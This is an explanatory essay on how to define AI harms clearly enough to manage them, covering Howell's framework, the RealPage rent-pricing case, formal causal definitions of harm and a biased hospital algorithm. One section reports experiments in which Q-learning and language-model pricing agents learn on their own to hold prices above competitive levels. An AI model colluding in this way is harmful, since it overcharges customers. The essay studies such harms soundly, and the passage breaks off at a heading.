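# Theories of harm for AI systems: what it takes to define a harm clearly enough to manage it

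## What a theory of harm is and why managing a harm needs one

A theory of harm explains who suffers a harm, compared with what, and through what chain of causes, clearly enough that someone can test it. Competition lawyers have long used the term when judging mergers. It entered the debate on artificial intelligence as governments began to write rules for AI systems and had to say what those rules should prevent. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation*, a short July 2024 post by Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, discusses the EU AI Act and an October 2023 White House executive order, since revoked. Both asked AI developers to manage risks of harm. Howell argued that anyone who wants to manage a harm must first be able to define it, which requires a theory of what the harm is and how it arises. They must also be able to detect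 it and to design an instrument that prevents it or reduces its effects.

### Define, detect, design

Managing a harm starts with defining it, because the other steps depend on the definition. An inspector told only that lending software is "harmful" does not know whether to examine the applications it rejected, the interest rates it set, or the security of applicants' bank details.

Detecting a harm means telling it apart from events that resemble it. Some harms are obvious to the person harmed, such as being hit by a car. But someone refused a loan usually cannot see how the bank treated similar applicants, so detecting unfair treatment requires comparing many decisions.

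An instrument is any means of acting on the harm, such as a ban, a design change, a warning, an inspection or a duty to pay compensation. Two of Howell's three tests are that an instrument must be effective, meaning it reduces the harm, and reliable, meaning it rarely acts where there is no harm (a false positive) or misses harm that is there (a false negative). Reliability is hard to achieve when the harm is rare. Suppose a tool screens 100,000 transactions, 100 of them harmful, and misjudges 1% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It catches 99 harmful transactions but also flags 999 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false.

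For the last test, Howell asks that detecting and managing the harm cost less than the loss expected if it occurs. A stricter version compares the cost with the part of the loss that the instrument averts, since few instruments avert all of it. If a harm has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and the instrument prevents a share *e* of it, the instrument is worth having if it costs less than *e* × *p* × *L*. With a 2 percent chance of a $10 million loss and an instrument that prevents half of it, the limit is $100,000. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Howell complains that under current risk-management schemes the developer judges reliability and cost by their effect on its own objectives and leaves out society's.

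### The basic terms

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, judged against a stated baseline, though this definition is difficult to make exact. The baseline is the situation with which we compare the actual outcome. Suppose a tenant pays $1,900 a month to a landlord who uses software to set rents. If she paid $1,850 last year, she is $50 a month worse off than before. If she would have paid $1,800 in a competitive market, she is $100 a month worse off by that comparison. If her landlord would have asked $1,900 without the software, the software has cost her nothing. Her rent is the same in each comparison, so a claim that she has been harmed means little without a stated baseline.

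The causal pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from a system and its use to the harm. A hazard is a source of potential harm. For example, a pricing program that could push up rents is a hazard even in a month when it does not. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

Writers on AI policy often use "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu point out in *The terminology of AI regulation* that "risk" refers to something that has not yet happened, and that laws differ in which word they are based on. The EU AI Act sets its requirements by level of risk, while Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act sorted systems by the harm they could do. Yet their example of AI risk in action is an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men over women. Any woman who missed out on a job because of such a tool has already been harmed, and she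 needs a different remedy from the one that would protect the next applicant.

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into products its developer never planned. The large language models behind chatbots are the main example. Howell says nobody can list all their potential harms in advance.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Multiplying probability by size is a common way to put a number on a risk. Howell's post wrongly attributes this idea of risk to the American economist Frank Knight, calling it risk "in the Knightian sense". In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. When people face a risk, they know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. Under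 uncertainty they cannot form such a group, generally because the situation is too close to unique. The product can therefore be calculated only for what Knight called risk, because under uncertainty there is no probability to multiply.

Knight observed that a business that knows the probabilities can turn its losses into a fixed cost. An insurer of 10,000 houses, each worth $200,000 and each with one chance in a thousand of burning down this year, can expect about ten fires and $2 million in claims, which it can cover by charging each owner $200. It cannot do this calculation for an event without comparable cases. Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was perfectly sharp, since even true uncertainties show some regularity when they are grouped. A new kind of accident can be uncertain when the first machine goes into service and become a calculable risk some years later.

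*Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people know which bad outcomes a course of action could lead to but know little or nothing about the probability of each. A theory of harm is still possible in these situations, because someone can describe the victim, the baseline and the pathway without knowing the likelihood. They cannot complete the cost calculation, though, because it needs the probability, *p*. Howell uses the term more broadly, for cases in which people understand neither the outcomes nor the probabilities. If nobody has thought of an outcome, nobody can define the harm, so it is clearer to reserve "Knightian uncertainty" for missing probabilities.

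Scholars disagree about how to make decisions without probabilities. The maximin rule tells the decision-maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein finds it tempting but sees serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology, and favours rules for specific uses together with ways of redressing harm afterwards, including insurance. Insurance is hard to reconcile with Knight's account, because an insurer needs a group of comparable cases to set a sound premium. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues by contrast that policymakers should deal with AI's future risks now, even though they are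 hard to quantify.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone could repair the harm later, as a landlord can by refunding an overcharged tenant. Nobody can compensate people killed in a catastrophe, and Howell also allows for stopping a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent.

### The term in competition law

Competition authorities have long faced this problem because they must often judge a merger before its effects appear. In the United Kingdom, guidelines from the Office of Fair Trading and the Competition Commission, OFT and CC (2010), set out "theories of harm" together with the "counterfactual", the baseline of what the market would look like without the merger. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over from both bodies, defines a theory of harm in its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) as a hypothesis about how a merger could weaken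 rivalry between firms. Rivalry gives firms reason to cut prices and improve quality, so customers are worse off when it weakens.

The CMA works mainly with a few such hypotheses. The merged company might raise prices by itself because its customers have lost their best alternative. The remaining suppliers might find it easier to coordinate. Or a company that buys its rivals' supplier might cut those rivals off. Investigators need different evidence for each hypothesis. To judge whether two neighbouring supermarkets would raise prices after a merger, it helps to ask shoppers where they would go if one closed. When the concern is that a supplier will cut off rivals, investigators learn more from checking whether those rivals could buy elsewhere than from asking shoppers what they would do.

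The CMA then tests the hypothesis. It has no fixed list of evidence and no set rule for ranking statistics against, for example, a company's internal documents, but it considers how each piece of evidence came about. If two companies have already merged and prices have not changed, the CMA may give that fact no weight, because the merged company has a reason to behave well until the investigation ends. At the first stage, the CMA asks whether there is a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. After a full inquiry, it asks whether that loss is more likely than not. The CMA may revise its theories as evidence comes in.

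These standards are demanding, but the CMA does not have to predict a particular price rise to meet them, and it does not normally quantify the loss to customers. Uncertainty about how a market will develop does not by itself prevent a finding. A theory of harm can therefore support a decision without a precise estimate of the harm, provided the authority has said what it expects to happen and why.

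The European Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines add a "theory of benefit", which is considered alongside the theory of harm from the start of a review, according to the law firm De Brauw's *Europe's new draft merger guidelines* (2026). This is relevant to Howell's cost test because an instrument that blocks a harm may also block a benefit, and the lost benefit is one of the instrument's costs.

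### Pricing software: a shared vendor

The competition lawyers' method applies to AI systems that set prices. The harm is that customers pay more than they would if sellers competed, which economists call paying supracompetitive prices. But this harm can come about in more than one way.

In the best-known US case, landlords allegedly harmed tenants through a shared vendor. RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the alleged pathway. RealPage collected private records from landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. It used these records both to train its models and to calculate the rents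 it recommended to competing landlords. Many landlords in the same city were therefore setting rents with a common model that used one another's confidential data. Built-in rules called guardrails added to the effect, as did meetings where landlords discussed pricing strategy. As a result, tenants could not get a competitive rent.

Because the department had described the pathway in such detail, it could aim the terms of its settlement at particular steps.

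| Step in the alleged pathway | Term of the settlement |
|---|---|
| The software used competitors' private data to recommend a rent | RealPage may use only the property owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| The models learned from competitors' recent leases | Private training data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force |
| Recommendations could not fall below a price floor but could rise above a ceiling | The limits must be symmetrical, and each landlord sets them |
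| Landlords discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not hold or encourage such discussions |

As an exception, owners with less than two years of records may use another owner's data if it comes from a different metropolitan area. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department may end it after four.

The department announced the deal in November 2025 (Rico, 2025, Associated Press), and a judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to WSOC-TV. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that shortly before the approval, the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement.

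Renters had brought their own lawsuits, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's pricing software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025.

Other cases continue. A group of states has asked the North Carolina court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

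None of these settlements establishes whether the software raised rents, or by how much. RealPage consented to the federal judgment without a trial or an admission. In the renters' case, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The theory of harm was clear enough for lawyers to write a remedy, but no trial has tested it in these proceedings.

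### Pricing software: programs that learn separately

High prices can also arise when sellers share nothing. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms in a competitive market learning to keep prices above the competitive level. It dates the concept to about 2015.

Calvano and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in 2020 by letting pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the program keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates it after seeing the result. In each round the programs set their prices at the same time, earned their profits and could then see what the others had charged. Nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not exchange messages, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. When the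 researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its own price for a while, and then both prices climbed back. This pattern of retaliation and recovery is important evidence that something holds the high price in place, since a program might also charge too much simply because it has failed to find a better price.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices in a repeated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

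It is less certain how far this carries over to real markets, because high prices last only if both sellers put enough value on future profit. In an invented example, two sellers each earn 10 a month while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 for one month, after which both drop to competitive prices and earn 4 a month each. Let δ be the value a seller places today on a dollar of next month's profit. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ), so a seller keeps its price high only if δ is at least 8/14, or about 0.57. If either seller's program has a lower δ, it undercuts the other, and both then drop to competitive prices.

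Most earlier experiments used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when language-model agents differ in patience or in how much they can see of competitors' past prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that timing and visibility also affect the stability of Q-learning programs, and that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon Marketplace. The experiments show that programs learning separately can raise prices, but how often this happens outside the laboratory is still unknown. Raising prices this way is harder in a rental market with many different landlords than in a simulation with two matching programs.

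The RealPage settlement would do little about pricing programs that separately learn to keep rents high. The programs in Calvano's experiment needed only their own results and their rivals' posted prices. The settlement leaves both available, since landlords may still use their own records and public data. Two landlords could each run software that complies with every term, and the two programs could still learn to keep rents high. Their tenants would suffer the same loss, against the same baseline, as if the landlords had shared private data. A few terms, such as the landlord's freedom to reject a recommended rent, might help in either situation, but the settlement mainly restricts the flow of private data, which programs that learn separately don't need.

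The legal basis would be weaker too. The department's claims about data sharing and aligned pricing rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and programs that learn separately may not involve any agreement. Investigators would also have less evidence, because contracts, data transfers and internal messages can reveal a shared vendor's role, while separate learning would show mainly in how each program responds to a rival's price cut. A regulator could test programs against one another before sellers use them, or limit how fast the programs may react to competitors' prices, though such a limit would also delay the price cuts that customers want.

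There may be other pathways. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, and consumers lose out as a result, without any agreement having been made.

### Five questions for every case

Howell's conditions and the competition authorities' method together give five questions that one can put to any AI system.

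1. **Who suffers the harm, and in what interest?** "Renters" is a better answer than "society", and "renters, through the price they pay" is better still, because it tells an investigator what to measure.
2. **Against what baseline?** The answer may be the situation before the system arrived, the same decision made by a person, or a market or product that works as it should. These can give different verdicts on the same facts.
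3. **By what causal pathway?** Where several pathways lead to the same harm, each needs its own description.
4. **What observation would show the harm?** The answer should include what would count against the theory. High rents alone do not separate shared data from learned pricing, or either of them from a shortage of apartments.
5. **Where on the pathway can an instrument act, with what errors and at what cost?** The costs include any benefits that the instrument blocks, and the answer should say who bears them.

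## A self-driving car that injures its passenger to avoid a worse crash

A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within eight seconds. It could alert Bob, who is at the wheel, but its manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take control. The software steers into the safety fence instead, and the impact injures Bob. If the car had done nothing, Bob and the other driver would both have suffered much worse injuries. Bob claims that the car harmed him and that, with a warning, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without getting hurt.

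Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use this invented case to test a mathematical definition of harm. They wanted one because the draft EU AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and because automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to rely on. The dispute is about the baseline and the causal pathway, two of the five questions a theory of harm has to answer, since everyone agrees on who was hurt and how badly.

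### What philosophers mean by harm

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the best-known philosophical definition of harm, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. If the car would have done nothing instead of hitting the fence, it did not harm Bob, because doing nothing would have left him worse off.

The philosopher Ben Bradley identified two serious problems with this account. One is preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have produced the same result. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The other problem is distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit someone. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with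 the clubs. The account therefore counts keeping them as a harm, which few people would accept.

Causal accounts hold that an act harms someone if it causes a state that is itself a harm for that person, but they differ on which states qualify. Elizabeth Harman's list includes pain, disease, disability and death, so Bob's injury would count whatever the alternative was. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state. Other causal accounts do compare alternatives. Bontly's requires that one event rather than another caused one state rather than another, and that the person is worse off as a result.

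Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent concepts. But even without the word "harm", a court deciding whether Bob deserves compensation must still compare his injury with something. Beckers and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from definitions that rely on the word "cause" without defining it.

### Building the definition

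They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables and a set of equations that describe how some variables depend on others. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the rest, which are called endogenous. The equations also show what would happen if someone stepped in and changed a variable by hand. The model of Bob's crash has five variables:

- **C** is 1 if a stationary car blocks the road.
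- **F** is 1 if the software steers towards the fence and 0 if it does not intervene. It steers towards the fence only when there is a stationary car, so F = C.
- **FH** is 1 if the car hits the fence, so FH = F.
- **CH** is 1 if the car hits the stationary car. This happens if C = 1 and FH = 0.
- **O** is the outcome for Bob. It is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

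The values of O are also utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for Bob. In the actual crash, C = 1, so F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5.

The next step is to define causation. The definition adapts earlier work by Halpern and is contrastive, meaning that it compares what happened with a particular alternative. An event X = x, rather than X = x′, caused outcome o rather than outcome o′ if three conditions hold:

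- **AC1.** X = x and outcome o both actually happened.
- **AC2.** If X had been x′, the outcome would have been o′. In checking this, one may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. If several events together make up the cause, no smaller group of them would be enough.

If no other variables are held fixed, AC2 is the "but-for" test, under which an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Holding some variables fixed solves the problem of preemption. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

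To separate harm from a failure to benefit, Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, *d*, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is his well-being without them. If he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could include the clubs. Similarly, leaving no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in much of Europe.

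An act then harms a person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms the person if it also meets a third:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- **H2.** The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** The alternative, with no other variables held fixed, would not have led to a worse outcome.

This splits the baseline into two parts: how well off the person could expect to be, and what else the agent could have done.

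### The verdict on Bob's crash

Suppose first that the default is for Bob to be unhurt, so *d* = 1, and that the software could only hit the fence or do nothing. Bob's actual utility of 0.5 is below the default, which satisfies H1. To test H2, we set F to 0 and hold CH at its actual value of 0. The car then hits neither the fence nor the stationary car, and O = 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused Bob to be mildly injured rather than unhurt, so the car harmed him.

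But the car did not strictly harm Bob. If F had been 0 and nothing else had been held fixed, the car would have hit the stationary car and O would have been 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified, because doing nothing would have strictly harmed him.

Someone might instead argue that once a stationary car blocked the road, Bob could expect nothing better than a mild injury, which sets the default at *d* = 0.5. His utility is then no longer below the default, so H1 fails and there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar choice in the case of Betty, whose rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her out of a river. They find it defensible to set her default at drowning, because getting out alive may be all that matters to her.

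The last step is to add a third option, F = 2, in which the car alerts Bob, and to change the assumption about his reactions so that he could have avoided both crashes. Alerting him would then have left him unhurt, so with *d* = 1 the car strictly harmed him.

| | Default: Bob unhurt (*d* = 1) | Default: Bob mildly injured (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob could not have reacted in time** | Harm, but not strict harm | No harm |
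| **Bob could have reacted in time** | Strict harm | No harm |

Researchers could test whether drivers can react in time by giving people eight seconds' warning in a simulator and counting the crashes. No experiment can settle the choice of default, because that depends on how a car should treat its passenger. The table also shows a weakness of the lower default, under which the car does not count as having harmed Bob even if a simple alert would have prevented his injury.

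The verdict of harm without strict harm is also disputable. It relies on a situation in which the car avoids both the fence and the obstacle, which was not possible if Bob could not react in time. The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg considered an essentially identical case and concluded there was no harm.

### The drone and the drowning soldier

Holding facts fixed in this way is harder to avoid in another example from the paper than in Bob's case, where it may look like a trick. A military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that it cannot clearly identify. There are two camps close together, one sheltering civilian refugees and the other belonging to rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone's software bases its decision only on the refugees' expected well-being and bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees' own. If it had not bombed the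 camp, the rebels would have killed the same people.

The counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that the drone did not harm the refugees, but under the definition of Beckers and colleagues it did. The rebels did not kill anyone in the camp, because the bomb killed the refugees first. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed no one and remove the bombing, the refugees survive. With survival as the default, the bombing harmed them. It harmed them strictly, because they would have been no worse off without it, whereas Bob would have been worse off without the fence.

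Richens and colleagues found a case in which the same step gives the wrong answer. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer stays put. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier, who would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Adding H3 does not help, because a rescue attempt would not have made the soldier worse off.

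### The missed tumour

A dispute about harm can be a dispute about the baseline, as in this medical example. A hospital uses an AI system to find tumours in brain scans and recommend surgery. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and a patient dies as a result. Both sides accept that the patient would probably have survived if a person had read the scan, and the family uses that survival as the baseline. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the baseline should include only what could have happened under that policy.

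Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default and do not take sides. The hospital's baseline is awkward, though, because no tumour the system missed could count as a harm as long as the system remained the best policy.

Suppose that out of 1,000 operable tumours, doctors would miss 50 and the system misses 20, including 15 that doctors would have found. The system then finds 45 tumours that doctors would have missed, for a net gain of 30. That is a good reason to use the system, but it does not show that the 15 patients whose tumours doctors would have found were unharmed. A hospital could reasonably keep the system and compensate those patients' families.

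### A default action instead of a default utility

Richens and colleagues make this split part of their definition. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Harm is the expected loss of utility in cases where the default would have turned out better, and benefit is the expected gain in cases where it would have turned out worse. They prove that an action's average effect relative to the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In the tumour example, where the default is for doctors to read the scans, the average effect is 45 − 15 = 30.

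The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either drug, 80 percent of patients survive, but doctors prefer the mild one. Compared with no treatment, the mild drug harms nobody, while the risky drug harms 10 percent of patients, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have recovered without it.

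Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get different figures for the same drugs. They compare each drug with all the alternatives and take recovery as the default. By their definition, the risky drug harms all of the 20 percent of patients it kills, since it kills them before the disease can. The mild drug harms 16 percent, because 20 percent of patients die after taking it and the risky drug would have cured four-fifths of them. The mild drug is less harmful than the risky one under both definitions, but it causes harm only under this one.

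Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would normally call the mild drug less effective for those patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. They also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, because the doctor's action was the default. Richens and colleagues say both examples use the wrong default for the question. They think the default should be the standard treatment when judging a negligent doctor, and no treatment when judging an allergic reaction.

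To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues let the user leave out some of an action's effects. In the drone case, that would mean ignoring the bombing's effect on the rebels. They think the user needs this freedom because two cases can have the same causal equations and still differ in whether the action is harmful. In one, a pickpocket steals $1 from a man just before a better pickpocket would have taken $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Intuitively, only the pickpocket does harm. Beckers and colleagues worry that this freedom lets users tailor the result, and they want a principled way to choose which effects to leave out.

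The rival definition, from Richens and colleagues, is easier to compute. Using the definition from Beckers and colleagues means checking many combinations of alternatives and fixed facts, which becomes impractical when a model has many variables, although they expect most models of harm to be small. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a statistical model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In that model, choosing a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90 percent while giving up only 2 percent of the drug's effect.

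### Who chooses the default?

Both definitions let the user choose the default utility, and that choice can decide which option counts as less harmful. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can either keep taking a medicine that holds her at a utility of 0.5 or have an operation that kills her with probability *p* and otherwise cures her completely. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of *p*, so the operation is less harmful whenever *p* is below 0.5. If she has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the medicine is less harmful.

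Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may agree on all the facts and differ only on the default, and the definition makes that difference explicit. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. Richens and colleagues add that other ordinary questions also depend on a comparison, such as whether a treatment is effective.

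This is a good answer to Bradley, because a word can be useful even if its meaning depends on a comparison. It is less helpful to a regulator, who needs to know before the crash which comparison to use. If the manufacturer may choose the default afterwards, it can pick one under which its car harmed nobody.

### What would have happened to one person

Another objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular person, because each patient either takes the drug or does not. A trial can show that 50 percent of untreated patients and 80 percent of treated patients survive, but not whether the 20 percent who died after treatment would have lived without it. Perhaps none would have, or perhaps all would. Compared with no treatment, the drug could harm anywhere from zero to 20 percent of patients, which is why the mild and the risky drug have identical trial results.

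Richens and colleagues accept that data alone cannot identify this kind of harm and that calculating it requires a causal model. Their figure of 10 percent depends on the assumption that a patient's allergy to the risky drug is unrelated to the patient's chance of recovering without treatment. The 16 percent in *Quantifying Harm* also depends on an assumption, that the drugs' effects are independent.

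Medical statisticians disagree about whether such a quantity should guide treatment. *Quantifying Harm* describes a debate in which Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating if the average effect is positive. A trial can measure that effect directly. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to the probability that treatment kills someone who would otherwise have recovered.

Sometimes the data narrow the range enough to be useful. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is about systems that give a human expert a shortlist of possible answers. Such a system can harm a decision only if the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate or bound the average harm from observational data, and the paper's method aims to keep it below a limit the user sets. In Bob's case, a simulator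 study could show what share of drivers would have avoided the crash, but not whether Bob would have.

### How much harm, and to how many people?

A yes-or-no verdict does not help a carmaker choose between two designs that both harm someone, so Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm as min(*d*, u(o′)) − u(o), or zero if that is negative. Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the better outcome in H2. If several outcomes qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

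The formula gives an odd result for Bob. With *d* = 1, hitting the fence causes a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing also causes a harm of 0.5, because it would have left him at 0 when the fence would have left him at 0.5. If the fence injury were a little worse, with a utility of 0.4, the fence would score 0.6 and the far more serious crash only 0.4. This happens because *Quantifying Harm* leaves out H3, on the view that it rarely matters. The paper also mentions a version that sets the harm to zero whenever H3 fails, which gives the fence a score of zero and ranks the two options correctly.

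Adding up harms across people raises further problems. The simplest method is to sum each person's expected harm. Even this avoids the notorious conclusion that a hospital should kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. If everyone's default is their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

The method works less well for small risks. In another of the paper's examples, a trip in a driverless car at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the passenger, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves that chance. A fast arrival has a utility of 1, a slow arrival 0.9, and death minus one million. With a default of 1, the expected harm per trip is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. By this measure the slower car is less harmful, but most people would still buy the faster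 one.

Beckers and colleagues respond by weighting the probabilities. If people treat a one-in-two-million risk as zero, the faster car causes no weighted harm, while the slower one still wastes their time. Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who argues that most people rank harms in a circle. They think that one early death is worse than five million headaches, and that exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than one early death, yet they think the headaches are worse than the risk. Beckers and colleagues point out that the risk comes from poisonous gas in one comparison and from driving to buy headache tablets in the other. People exaggerate an unfamiliar danger and ignore a familiar one, so they give the two risks different weights.

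This explains the judgements but does not justify them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. A regulator that weighed risks as the public does would repeat that mistake. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to consider how people ought to weigh risks as well as how they do.

A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random from a population of 100,000 seems fairer than one that harms 1,000 people from the same poor minority. *Quantifying Harm* adds a penalty when the average harm to a group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set amount. Someone must choose the penalty and the threshold, and must list the protected groups in advance.

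### Later uses

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has since proposed that developers of high-risk AI systems should provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would be based on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The paper, which Halpern co-wrote, suggests the default-utility definition of harm as a starting point for the specification, but describes applying it in a complex model of the world as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

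Harm is easier to define for a system with one job. A specification for a self-driving car can combine traffic laws with a requirement not to injure people. A general-purpose assistant may need a much broader definition, and whether its advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the user's life. Developers can use a proxy that is easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop tracking harm once developers optimise a system to satisfy it.

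Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can learn about the harm an AI agent expects to cause. They assume that the agent uses a model of the world to make its choices and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome under the agent's decision and *q* the chance under a default decision. The expected harm is the probability that the default would have turned out well and the agent's decision turns out badly. It must be at least *q* − *p*, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *q* and 1 − *p*. (The paper's printed formula mistakenly has *p* in place of 1 − *p*.) For either of the two drugs, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8. An agent that prescribes one of them might expect to harm nobody or as many as one patient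 in five, and an observer could not tell which from its record of prescriptions and recoveries.

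## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Researchers can compare large groups of patients who received the same score, even though nobody can observe how one patient would have fared under a different decision. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, made this comparison for commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers traced the gap to the developer's decision to predict medical costs, then worked with the developer on a correction.

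### How the software chose patients

The software serves "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and they buy software to predict those needs instead of directly estimating how each person would do with and without the program. By industry estimates, tools like this score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

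The tool used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital where the researchers worked, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, doctors were prompted to consider the program for them.

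The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all of them insured. They could see the software's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a commercial product.

### Same score, different health

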